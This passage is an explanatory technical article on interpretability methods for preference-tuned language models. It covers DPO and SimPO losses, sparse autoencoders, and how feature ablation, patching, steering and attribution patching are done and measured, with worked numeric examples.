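# Testing which concepts a preference-tuned language model depends on, by ablating and patching its features

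## What does it mean for a preference-tuned model to depend on a concept?

A preference-tuned language model has been trained further on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, to make responses like the chosen one more likely. The pairs show which response was chosen but not why. A chosen answer may be more accurate than its rival and also longer, politer and full of bullet points, and training can raise its probability through any of these properties. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) divides the properties of a response into core features, which determine the preference, and spurious features, which only correlate with it in the training data. Both kinds can help predict which response was chosen, so a model can lower its training loss by using spurious features. Two models could therefore reach the same loss even if one relies on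 accuracy and the other on bullet points.

Researchers try to tell such models apart by finding something in the model's internal activations that corresponds to a concept, removing it, and measuring the effect on the output or the loss. Saying that a model depends on a concept roughly means predicting the result of that experiment. Stating the prediction exactly requires more technical detail.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

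A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the text so far into a vector (a list of numbers), passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and converts the result into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. To write a response, the model draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs again. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and its log-probability is the sum of their log-probabilities.

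Most current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer has two parts. The attention block moves information between token positions. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector it receives: each computes an update and adds it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, and leaving out a normalisation step, layer ℓ computes

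h′_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn(h_(ℓ−1))

h_ℓ = h′_ℓ + MLP(h′_ℓ)

The running vector h is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all the layers pass information through it. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added.

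This makes the residual stream a convenient place to intervene. Editing it after layer 12 changes what all the later layers receive, and the rest of the network then runs as usual on the edited vector. But because the design is additive, information that a layer has added stays in the stream until a later layer removes it, as Elhage and colleagues point out. This happens even if no later layer uses the information.

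### Training on chosen and rejected responses

In training, a language model is a policy, a rule π that assigns a probability π(y | x) to each possible response y to a prompt x. Preference optimisation adjusts this policy. Here, the base model is the model before that adjustment, even if it has already been fine-tuned, and the tuned model is the model after it.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the older method, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes its three phases. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good example responses. They then sample pairs of responses, ask people to pick the better one, and fit a reward model to the picks. The reward model is often a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number r. The fit usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which people choose response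 A over response B with probability σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give each response an even chance, and a response with a much higher reward is almost certain to be chosen. In the last phase, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to earn high reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a coefficient β times the KL divergence, which measures how much the two models' probability distributions differ. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applied RLHF to OpenAI's GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT.

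Direct preference optimisation (DPO) replaces the reward model and reinforcement learning of RLHF with one loss function. Rafailov and colleagues take the known formula for the best policy under the RLHF objective and solve it for the reward. The result is β · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], where π_ref is a frozen reference model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so substituting the reward into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss for training the policy directly. Each training step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, and the step is larger the more the policy's implied reward favours the rejected response.

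SimPO, for "simple preference optimization", drops the reference model as well. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, objected that DPO's implied reward is not the quantity that governs generation. A policy can satisfy DPO's ordering and still find the rejected response likelier, token for token, than the chosen one; in their experiments only about half of the training pairs came out in the right order by that measure. Their loss for a single pair, with y_w the chosen response (the winner) and y_l the rejected one (the loser), is

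loss = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) · log π(y_w | x) − (β/|y_l|) · log π(y_l | x) − γ )

Here |y| is the number of tokens in a response, so log π(y | x)/|y| is its average log-probability per token. Averaging matters because a longer response multiplies more token probabilities and so tends to have a lower total log-probability. The constant β sets the scale of the reward. The constant γ is the target margin by which the reward of the chosen response has to exceed that of the rejected one before the loss becomes small. The outer −log σ makes the loss large when the bracket is negative and close to zero when the bracket is well above zero.

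Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, used this loss with β = 10 and γ = 5 to train a small add-on that adjusts the internal features of two of Google's open Gemma 2 models. Suppose the chosen response has an average log-probability of −1.0 per token and the rejected one −1.2, which correspond to typical token probabilities of about 37% and 30%. Multiplying by β gives rewards of −10 and −12, which differ by 2. Subtracting the margin γ leaves −3, so the loss is −log σ(−3) = ln(1 + e³) = 3.05. If removing a feature from the model shrinks the gap between the two averages from 0.2 to 0.1, the rewards differ by only 1, subtracting the margin leaves −4, and the loss rises to ln(1 + e⁴) = 4.02.

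| Gap in average log-probability | Gap × β | Minus γ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 2 | −3 | 3.05 |
| 0.1 | 1 | −4 | 4.02 |
| 0 (indifferent) | 0 | −5 | 5.01 |
| −0.1 (rejected response likelier) | −1 | −6 | 6.00 |

The model in the example already favours the chosen response, but its loss is still 3.05 because the gap is smaller than the margin of 0.5. In this range, reducing the gap by 0.1 raises the loss by about 1. For a pair with a gap of 1.0, the same reduction raises the loss by only about 0.01, so a feature can affect the log-probabilities just as much and barely change the loss. The loss also stays the same when an intervention shifts the average log-probabilities of both responses equally. If an intervention lowered both averages by 3, the model might well be writing gibberish, but the loss would still be 3.05.

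### Why features and not neurons

Single neurons, the units in the middle of an MLP, are the most obvious things to remove, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. Removing such a neuron removes a bit of each concept.

The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network encodes more features than its activations have dimensions. For example, a two-dimensional activation space could represent three features with directions 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the activation lies along its direction, and taking the dot product with each feature's direction gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero, changes these readings to 1, 0 and 0, so the network can represent any one of the three features without error. But when the first two are active together,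 they interfere, and the readings become 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Superposition therefore works well only if features are rarely active at the same time. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses this kind of model and states that m dimensions have room for only m feature directions at right angles, so any further directions must overlap with the rest. Individual axes then respond to several features, as polysemantic neurons do.

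It remains unsettled how far real models work this way. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which introduced the small model, found its predictions consistent with what researchers observe in real neurons but called the details of the geometry much more uncertain. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis, since polysemantic neurons can arise without it. Neurons may also be more useful for analysis than their reputation suggests. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons described a model's computation as sparsely as learned features did, and that about a hundred neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of subject–verb agreement.

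That result does not carry over to the residual stream. No operation there singles out individual coordinates, so rotating the whole space, along with the weights that read and write it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. A concept in the residual stream may therefore lie along any direction, and researchers have to find which one.

The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Given an activation x, its encoder computes a list of feature activations f, and its decoder rebuilds an approximation x̂ from them:

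f = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · f + b_dec

Each column of the matrix W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the matching entry of f is that feature's activation, which is zero or positive. (Many papers say "latent" for what is called a feature here.) The list f is much longer than x. For the smaller of their two models, Ferrao and colleagues used a dictionary of about 65,000 features, of which 73 were active at a typical token. Training minimises

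loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α · ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the feature activations times a constant α, and it pushes most of them to zero. A higher α leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse. Other SAEs get sparsity differently, for instance by keeping only the k largest activations. In every design, the reconstruction x̂ misses some part of the activation x, and the difference, x − x̂, is the reconstruction error.

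The SAE's training loss does not involve the language model's later layers or its output. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) mentions that researchers commonly interpret SAE features as features that the model uses in its computation. The SAE's training alone does not justify this interpretation. It rewards a dictionary for describing activations compactly, so a direction with large activations is worth describing whether or not the model uses it.

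### Where the labels come from

An SAE produces numbered directions, and another language model usually names them afterwards. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) followed a procedure that OpenAI researchers had devised for neurons. They collected passages on which a feature was active and had GPT-4 write a short description of what the passages had in common. A language model then used the description to predict the feature's activation on other passages. They scored the description by the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

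Many of the scores were low. The first five features in one of their dictionaries, taken in arbitrary order, included "legal terms and court case references" at 0.19, names of people at 0.33 and words beginning with "w" at 0.55. The description "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which is worse than useless. SAE features scored higher on average than neurons and the other directions tried, but the advantage almost disappeared in the last layer.

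A label of this kind also summarises the text on which a feature is active, which can differ from what the feature does. Cunningham and colleagues describe a feature that responds to certain apostrophes. Removing it most harmed the prediction of "s", the likely next token in a word such as "let's". A labeller that looks only at the input would write "apostrophes" rather than "predicts s", which describes the feature's effect on the output.

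### Representation, change and dependence

Once we have identified a tuned model's features, we can ask which concepts the model represents, which of its features training changed, and which features its behaviour or training loss depends on. Papers easily conflate these three questions, but each requires different evidence.

Recovering a concept from a model's activations is enough to show that the model represents it. Researchers can do this with an active SAE feature that has a good label, or with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property of the text from the activations. Probes succeed rather easily. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) reports a comparison by Voita and Titov in which a probe reached 97.5% accuracy on a real linguistic task and 91.9% on a control task that used a randomly assigned label for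 each word. The random labels presumably played no part in the model's computation. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites work by Ravichander and colleagues in which probes recovered properties that the model did not need for its task.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that adds three digits, i, j and k. Its three hidden units hold i + j, i + j + k, and k, and its output is the value of the middle unit. For the digits 2, 3 and 4, the hidden units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. Changing the first unit to zero or a thousand leaves the output at 9. Yet a probe could read i + j perfectly from that unit, which could wrongly suggest that the network first adds two digits and then adds the third.

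Showing that training changed a feature requires comparing the base model with the tuned one. Researchers run both models on the same text and compare their activations, or train a single sparse dictionary (a crosscoder) on both models together. Finding a difference does not show that it affects the tuned model's behavior.

Showing that a model depends on a concept requires an intervention. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) argued early on that extracting information from a representation does not measure its influence on the model's behaviour. To measure that influence, one removes the property and observes what the model does without it.

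In an invented example, an SAE feature in a tuned model is labeled "polite phrasing". Its average activation is 4.0 on chosen responses and 0.5 on rejected ones. In the base model, its average on the same chosen responses was only 1.0. So the model represents politeness, and training strengthened the feature. The obvious explanation is that the raters preferred polite responses and the model learned to produce them.

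Now suppose, for simplicity, that the gap in average log-probability between the two responses is a weighted sum of the differences in their features. Moya and colleagues analyse DPO with a policy much like this, in which a feature contributes to the reward difference by its weight times the amount by which the two responses differ in it. Let the gap be the 0.2 of the worked example, and let it break down as follows:

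gap = 0 × 3.5 (politeness) + 0.2 × 0.5 (bulleted lists) + 0.1 (everything else) = 0.2

Removing the politeness feature leaves the gap at 0.2 and the loss at 3.05. Removing the list feature, whose activation differs between the responses by only a seventh as much, reduces the gap to 0.1 and raises the loss to 4.02. The loss therefore depends on lists but not on politeness. The activations alone (4.0, 0.5, 1.0) could not have shown this, because the information is in the later layers' weights.

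A feature can have a weight of zero for several reasons. An early layer can write a direction into the residual stream that no later layer reads. Two later layers can read it and produce updates that cancel. Or the feature can raise the average log-probability of the chosen and rejected responses by the same amount, so that the model uses politeness in writing but the preference loss doesn't change. Because of this last case, a claim of dependence has to name the outcome as well as the feature. Training can still strengthen a feature that doesn't affect the loss, because many features share the same weights and an update that changes one can easily alter others.

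Comparing activations before and after training can also miss a change in what the model depends on. In Moya and colleagues' model, the features are fixed and training adjusts only the weights on them. The activations would therefore stay the same even if the policy had gone from ignoring lists to relying on them.

Barez and colleagues reserve the word "feature" for structures that are causally relevant to the concept, so the idle politeness direction would not qualify. Most of the SAE literature uses the word for any entry in the dictionary. This looser usage is harmless if nobody treats an entry's label as evidence that the model uses it. Ferrao and colleagues make the same point about their own data, noting that how often a feature is active does not show how useful it is, and they went on to intervene.

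Even an intervention supports conclusions only about the inputs researchers tested. On those inputs, a feature was necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails when they remove the feature, and sufficient if the behaviour appears when they supply it. A feature can be sufficient without being necessary, because the model may have a second route to the same output. The result also depends on what replaces the removed feature's value. Zero, the feature's average and its value on some other text are all reasonable choices, but they may give different results.

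## How is a feature ablated, patched or steered, and how is the effect measured?

Ablation, patching and steering all change a feature's activation and then let the rest of the model run. Ablation sets the activation to zero or another value meant to carry no information about the input, patching replaces it with its value from another run, and steering adds a chosen amount to it.

### One intervention, step by step

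Suppose the residual stream after some layer holds the activation x = (2.0, 1.0, 0.4) at one token position. A tiny dictionary has two features with the directions d₁ = (1, 0, 0) and d₂ = (0, 1, 0), and its biases are zero. Ablating the first feature takes six steps:

1. Run the model up to this layer and encode x. Say the encoder returns f = (1.8, 1.0).
2. Decode f to get the reconstruction x̂ = (1.8, 1.0, 0), and save the reconstruction error x − x̂ = (0.2, 0, 0.4).
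3. Edit one feature: f′ = (0, 1.0).
4. Decode f′ to get (0, 1.0, 0) and add the saved error, which gives x′ = (0.2, 1.0, 0.4).
5. Put x′ in the place of x and run the remaining layers.
6. Read the metric and compare it with its value in the unedited run.

Everything except the edited feature cancels, so steps 2 to 4 reduce to one line, where f_j and f′_j are the old and new activations of feature j:

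x′ = x + (f′_j − f_j) · d_j

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, write zero ablation, mean ablation and steering in this form. In the example, x had 2.0 along d₁, but the edit subtracts only 1.8. The other 0.2 was in the reconstruction error and stays in the stream. The ablation therefore removes what the dictionary assigns to the feature, which may be less than everything the model encodes about the concept.

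A response has many tokens, so researchers also have to decide where to make the edit. Guo and colleagues ablated features at every position except the first. On GPT-2 and two Gemma models, measuring only at the last position would have missed a noticeable estimated effect in about a third of the feature–task pairs they had selected. In almost all of these pairs, the feature was never active there.

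If the researcher forgets to add the error back in step 4, the later layers receive (0, 1.0, 0), and the result combines the effects of the ablation and the poor reconstruction. The effect of the reconstruction can be large. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M, a small open model, with their reconstructions, perplexity rose from 25 to 40 even though they ablated no features. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so the loss rose by ln 40 − ln 25 = 0.47. If ablating a feature alone raises the loss by 0.02, a researcher who omits the error would measure an increase of about 0.49, and would measure 0.47 even for a feature that was never active in the text.

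Comparing the ablated reconstruction with the intact one would subtract the 0.47. But both runs would then use a damaged model, in which the feature may matter more or less than in the original.

### Zero, the average or a donor's value

The size of an ablation effect depends on the value that replaces the feature's activation. Let the metric be m = a + 0.5b, where a and b are the activations of two features. On the input under study, a = 3 and b = 2, so m = 4. The average of a over similar inputs is 2, and a = 0.5 on another input, the donor.

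| New value of a | New m | Measured effect | What the effect measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero ablation) | 1 | 3 | The feature's whole contribution, compared with its absence |
| 2 (mean ablation) | 3 | 1 | The contribution of this input's departure from the average |
| 0.5 (resample ablation) | 1.5 | 2.5 | The contribution of the difference between this input and the donor |

All three numbers are correct. If an assistant has a formality feature with a value of 2 in every response, zero ablation gives an effect of 2 and mean ablation gives 0. The model depends on the feature, but the feature can't explain why responses differ. For preference data, the donor's value is often the most relevant, because patching it in can show what would happen if the chosen response were only as polite as the rejected one.

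Another problem with mean ablation is that positive and negative effects can cancel. On an input with a = 1, replacing a with its mean of 2 raises m, so the effect is −1. In a linear model like this one, the signed effects average to exactly zero over the whole dataset, however much the model relies on a. Researchers therefore need to average the absolute effects, measure a loss, or restrict the test to inputs chosen in advance.

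Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider mean ablation slightly more principled than zero ablation, since zero has no special meaning for an ordinary activation. Zero does have a special meaning for an SAE feature, which is inactive on most tokens. The mean is the less clear choice for these features because it depends on which tokens are included. A feature that is active on 1% of tokens, always with strength 4, has a mean of 0.04 over all tokens and 4 over the tokens where it is active. Replacing a value of 4 with 0.04 is practically zero ablation, and replacing it with 4 does nothing.

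*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways a replacement can harm the output, deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information that later layers would have used. Spoofing inserts false information, so that the model either treats the input as a different one or receives a combination of activations that never occurred in training. A measure of importance should count only the harm from deletion.

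Their remedy, optimal ablation, is to replace the activation with the constant a* that keeps the ablated model's predictions as close as possible, on average, to those of the full model:

a* = the value of c that minimises E[ L( M(x, a = c), M(x) ) ]

Here M(x) is the full model's prediction, M(x, a = c) is its prediction with a fixed at c, and L is a loss that measures the difference. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark of interpretability methods, finds the constant a* by starting at the average and adjusting it by gradient descent. No replacement that ignores the input can give a lower loss than a*, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants and a* is the best constant. Any additional loss under another such method must therefore come from spoofing. In the linear example, with squared error as the loss, a* is the average, 2.

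In a real network, the ablation methods give very different results. Li and Janson ablated the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, a task in which the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the right name. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 33% of the loss from mean ablation, 18% of that from resample ablation and 11% of that from zero ablation. So most of the loss measured by the usual methods came from spoofing. It is doubtful that this holds for SAE features, at least under zero ablation, because later layers regularly receive a zero from such a feature. A drawback of optimal ablation is that its constant is fitted to the test inputs, so it shows how well the model could do without the feature rather than how the model behaves when the feature is simply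 off.

### Patching from one input to another

Activation patching is resample ablation with a donor prompt chosen to differ from the input in one respect. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three runs. The clean run uses a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" (answer: Paris) and saves the activations. The corrupted run uses "The Colosseum is in" (answer: Rome). The patched run repeats the corrupted prompt but replaces one activation with the corresponding one from the clean run. If the model now favours Paris, that clean activation carried information about which landmark the prompt named.

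The second prompt determines which concept the experiment tests. Heimersheim and Nanda list several prompts to pair with "The Colosseum is in". An Italian version of the sentence shows where the model represents the language, while "The Louvre is in" shows where it handles the landmark. Both pairs would miss a feature that is equally active on the two prompts, even if the answer depends on it.

Some experiments corrupt the prompt by adding random noise to its token vectors. Kevin Meng and colleagues did this in 2022 to locate where a model recalls facts. Zhang and Nanda compared adding noise with swapping the key words for similar ones. In GPT-2 XL, the peak effect was two to five times as high with noise as with word swaps, so the same model could appear to store facts in a few layers or spread them much more widely, depending on the method. Zhang and Nanda recommend word swaps, partly because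 noise produces unnatural activations.

Patching by position is difficult with preference data because it requires corresponding tokens, and chosen and rejected responses rarely have the same length or structure. A researcher can instead write a minimally edited pair, such as two versions of an answer that differ only in whether they use a polite phrase or a neutral one with the same number of tokens. A researcher can also replace the feature's activation with its average over rejected responses, but this no longer tests a specific pair.

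Cunningham and colleagues applied patching to SAE features. They ran Pythia-410M on a sentence about Alice and Bob and on a version with Bob changed to Vanessa. They then edited the residual stream of the first run at every position i:

x′_i = x_i + Σ_(j ∈ F) (c̄_(i,j) − c_(i,j)) · f_j

In their notation, f_j is the direction of feature j, c_(i,j) and c̄_(i,j) are its activations in the original and the Vanessa run, and F is the set of patched features. They added features to F one by one, in an order that a search algorithm chose using 50 such sentences, and measured how close the output came to that of the Vanessa run. Reaching a given closeness took fewer patches with the sparse features than with principal components, which are the directions in which the activations vary most.

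Even patching every feature would not have made the two runs identical, because the formula keeps the original sentence's reconstruction error. The result is the Vanessa reconstruction plus the Bob error. Sparser dictionaries had larger errors, so their best achievable match was worse. A behaviour that persists after patching all features may therefore depend on something outside the dictionary.

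### Necessity and sufficiency

The patch can go in either direction. Restoring, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising, copies a clean activation into the corrupted run and measures how much of the clean behaviour returns. Corrupting, which they call noising, copies a corrupted activation into the clean run and measures how much of that behaviour is lost. Restoring tests whether a set of features is sufficient when everything else starts from the corrupted input, and corrupting tests whether the set is necessary when everything else starts from the clean one.

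Real effects are usually partial, so it helps to express them as a share of the difference between the clean and the corrupted run:

share restored = (m_patched − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted)

share lost = (m_clean − m_patched) / (m_clean − m_corrupted)

On the earlier metric, the clean input scores 4 and a corrupted input with a = 0.5 and b = 1 scores 1. Restoring a in the corrupted input gives 3 + 0.5 = 3.5, which recovers 83% of the difference. Corrupting a in the clean input gives 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, which loses 83% of the difference. In an additive model, restoring a feature and corrupting it always give the same percentage.

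Restoring a feature and corrupting it give different measures of its importance when features interact. If m = *a* × *b*, with clean values *a* = 3 and *b* = 2 and corrupted values *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 1, then m is 6 when clean and 0.5 when corrupted. Restoring *a* alone gives 3 × 1 = 3, which recovers 45% of the difference. Corrupting *a* alone gives 0.5 × 2 = 1, which removes 91% of it. A researcher who only restored *a* would think it moderately important, while one who only corrupted it would think it nearly indispensable.

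Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the extremes with logic gates:

| How the output uses A and B | Restore A alone | Corrupt A alone |
|---|---|---|
| Both are required (A AND B) | No effect | Behaviour fails |
| Either is enough (A OR B) | Behaviour returns | No effect |

In the AND circuit, A is necessary but not sufficient. The OR circuit can work without A, even though A is sufficient, so ablating A alone would wrongly suggest that it plays no part. This kind of redundancy is common enough in language models that it is covered separately later.

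A late feature can also pass the sufficiency test merely by summarising an earlier computation. In another example from Heimersheim and Nanda, an imaginary model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone brings the answer back, because its clean value already reflects the head's output. Restoring the head alone fails when "Peace" is still corrupted. Corrupting either the head or the neuron breaks the answer.

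Patching several components together can have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. When Zhang and Nanda restored groups of 3, 5 and 10 neighbouring MLP layers in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the single-layer effects. Testing a claim about a set of features therefore requires intervening on the whole set at once.

### Patching from one model to another

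Researchers can also patch between models by giving the same text to the base model and the tuned model and copying an activation from one to the other. Because the tokens match exactly, every difference between the runs comes from training. For SAE features, this requires one dictionary that works on both models, so that a feature has the same meaning in each.

In the invented politeness example, the feature's average activation on chosen responses was 1.0 in the base model and 4.0 in the tuned model. Copying the tuned value into the base model adds 3.0 times the feature's direction. If the base model then favours the chosen responses more, strengthening the feature is sufficient for part of the change in preference. Copying the base value into the tuned model subtracts the same amount. If the tuned model's preference then weakens, the stronger feature was necessary for part of that change.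 Zero ablation would instead subtract 4.0 times the direction, which also removes the activation of 1.0 that was there before training.

*Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of patching on base and instruction-tuned Llama models. The main test case was an instruction to write in capital letters. Ablating a few attention heads in the middle layers sharply reduced compliance, but restoring those heads in the base model recovered little of it. The heads were therefore necessary but not sufficient, and Sun and colleagues think the heads pass on and combine a signal that earlier parts of the tuned model produce.

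To find those earlier parts, they copied weights instead of activations. They took one attention head or MLP neuron, gave the base model the tuned weights for it, and ran the base model on the same prompt. This differs from activation patching in what the component receives. A copied activation already contains the work of all the earlier tuned layers, whereas a component with copied weights has to produce its effect from the base model's own activations. Their score for a component c is

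E(c) = average of [F(base with tuned weights for c) − F(base)] / [F(tuned) − F(base)]

where F measures how closely an internal activation matches a direction associated with following the instruction. A score of 1 means that a single component recovers the whole difference. The highest scores went mostly to neurons in early layers, and restoring a set of these neurons recovered much more of the behaviour than restoring the heads.

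The two methods picked out largely different components, so the place where training put the behaviour can differ from the place where the behaviour becomes effective. The evidence concerns heads and neurons, and covers six instruction types chosen because the direction behind F worked well for them. Weights aren't divided into SAE features, so weight patching can't test a labelled feature directly, but it can check whether earlier layers learned to produce the feature or later layers learned to use it.

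### Steering and its dose

Steering adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the residual stream:

x′ = x + s · d_j

The dose, s, is hard to interpret without knowing the feature's normal range. If a politeness feature never exceeds 8 in ordinary text, s = 2 is a modest increase, while s = 40 pushes the feature far outside that range. Guo and colleagues therefore expressed their doses in standard deviations of the feature or in multiples of its highest observed activation. A related method, clamping, sets the feature to a fixed value instead of adding to its current value.

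A negative dose differs from ablation. Subtracting 3 from a feature with an activation of 3 turns it off, but subtracting 5 leaves −2, a value the encoder can't produce. A negative dose also changes the activation where the feature is already inactive, while zero ablation has no effect there.

Large doses also weaken everything else in the activation, because transformer layers rescale their input to a standard length before processing it. Suppose x has length 10 and the feature's direction is at a right angle to it. Adding a dose of 5 makes the length √125 = 11.2, and rescaling leaves the original content at 89% of its former strength. With a dose of 30, the length is √1000 = 31.6 and only 32% remains. If the model then stops giving factual detail and becomes effusively polite, the rescaling may have caused the loss of detail, rather than the politeness.

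Steering can show that adding a feature at a particular strength is enough to produce a behavior. If adding a feature makes responses polite, later layers can turn its direction into polite text, but the model may not use that feature when it writes politely without steering. The evidence that it does is stronger if the effect begins at low strengths and grows steadily than if it appears only far outside the feature's usual range.

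### Estimating the effects from gradients

Testing features one at a time is slow. With 73 active features per token, as in the smaller of the two models that Ferrao and colleagues studied, a 200-token response has 14,600 combinations of feature and position to ablate, each requiring its own run. Neel Nanda's 2023 post *Attribution Patching* introduced a shortcut that estimates all of these effects from a gradient:

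estimated change in m = (f′_j − f_j) · ∂m/∂f_j

The derivative ∂m/∂f_j is the rate at which the metric changes as feature j increases from its current value. It equals the dot product of d_j with the gradient of m at x, and one backward pass computes that gradient for every position. For m = a + 0.5b, the derivative with respect to a is 1, so the estimated change from zero ablation of a is (0 − 3) × 1 = −3, which is exact.

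Guo and colleagues tested such estimates on SAE features in four models. For weak steering, the estimated and measured effects were nearly equal. When ablating a single feature had any effect, the estimate got the direction right in 91% to 97% of cases. In one example, chosen after the main analysis, they gave Gemma-2-9B the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature ranked first on a statistical measure of association had almost no effect. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised the probability of "Turkish" from 0.349 to 0.403, even though the edit was only a quarter as large. The gradient-based estimates were close to both results. But when features were steered at five times the highest observed activation, the measured effect differed from the estimate by more than half the estimate's size for most features.

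Attribution patching extends the metric's local slope in a straight line, so its estimate fails where the metric curves, and preference losses curve strongly. For example, under the SimPO loss with β = 10 and γ = 5, a pair whose chosen response leads by 1.0 in average log-probability has a loss of 0.007, with a slope of −0.067 with respect to the gap. If ablating a feature eliminates the whole gap, the model no longer prefers either response. The estimated increase in loss is 0.067, but the true increase is 5.0, so attribution patching on the loss would rank the feature near the bottom. Taking the gradient of the gap instead, and then computing the loss from the estimated gap, avoids this particular error.

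Curvature inside the model is harder to avoid. *AtP* (2024) identified two ways attribution patching misses important components. First, an attention head that already gives nearly all its weight to one token barely responds to a small change, so its gradient is close to zero even when a large change would shift its attention to another token. Second, a component can have a positive effect through one path and a negative one through another. If the estimates are +5 and −5, the component appears irrelevant, although the true effects might be +5 and −3. The paper proposes recomputing the attention weights exactly to fix the first problem, and dropping random parts of the gradient so that the estimates in the second no longer cancel.

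For attention heads, *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) instead proposes estimating all the effects and using second derivatives to correct only those that a reliability score marks as suspect. Sun and colleagues used a similar gradient estimate for their weight patches. On a 13-billion-parameter model, it scored the neurons in 28 seconds, against about 20 days for the exact method, but only 49% of the exact method's top thousand neurons were also in the estimate's top thousand. Gradients are therefore useful for drawing up a shortlist to test with exact interventions, though a feature missing from the shortlist may still matter.

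### Choosing a metric

The last step, reading a metric, affects the conclusion as much as the edit does. Four metrics are common in work on preference-tuned models.

| Metric | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability difference, chosen minus rejected | How strongly the model separates two given responses | Either response may have caused the change, and general damage also changes it |
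| KL divergence from the unedited model | Any change in the next-token probabilities | Trivial and important changes count equally |
| Preference loss | The effect on the training objective | Hardly changes for pairs well above the margin |
| Graded generations | The behaviour that users would see | Noisy, and small effects may not change the grade |

Zhang and Nanda recommend measuring the effect by the difference between the logits of a right and a wrong answer. A component that raises both logits equally leaves this difference unchanged, so the metric isolates the choice between the two answers. Heimersheim and Nanda also trust this metric most, partly because components add to the residual stream, which makes their contributions to the logits roughly additive.

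Raw probability works less well as a measure. Adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Probability also can't fall below zero, which can hide negative effects. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the corrupted run gave the right answer a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that, and the metric missed an attention head known to make the right answer less likely.

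For single tokens, the logit difference equals the log-probability difference, because softmax divides both tokens' exponentiated logits by the same total. The two can differ for whole responses, because the chosen and rejected responses provide different contexts, and so different totals, after the first token where they diverge. Researchers therefore have to sum log-probabilities over each response, and they usually also divide by its length, as SimPO does.

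Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a difference metric can improve when an edit breaks the model. Suppose the rejected response has a higher log-probability than the chosen one, by 0.1 per token, so that the SimPO loss is 6.00. An edit that makes the model assign equal probability to every token reduces the gap to zero and lowers the loss to 5.01. If the chosen response was originally ahead by 0.2 per token, the same damage raises the loss from 3.05 to 5.01, and the edited feature appears to encode a preference. Reporting each response's log-probability separately would reveal the damage in both cases, because both log-probabilities would fall sharply.

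KL divergence would also register that damage. It is the sum of p · ln(p/q) over all tokens, where p is a token's probability before the edit and q is its probability after. Suppose an edit lowers the probability of one opening word from 0.6 to 0.3 and raises another's from 0.3 to 0.6. The divergence is 0.21 whether the words are "Sure" and "Certainly" or "Yes" and "No". KL divergence is therefore a good test of whether an edit changed the model's output probabilities, but it can't show whether the edit affected a preference.

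With graded generations, the edited model writes its own responses, and people, another model or a program score them. These scores are often coarse, such as pass or fail. If five features each contribute a fifth of what makes a response pass, removing any one of them might make every response fail, or it might make none fail. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore prefer continuous metrics when searching for components and accept pass–fail scores for confirming a finished hypothesis.

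### Fixed text and free generation

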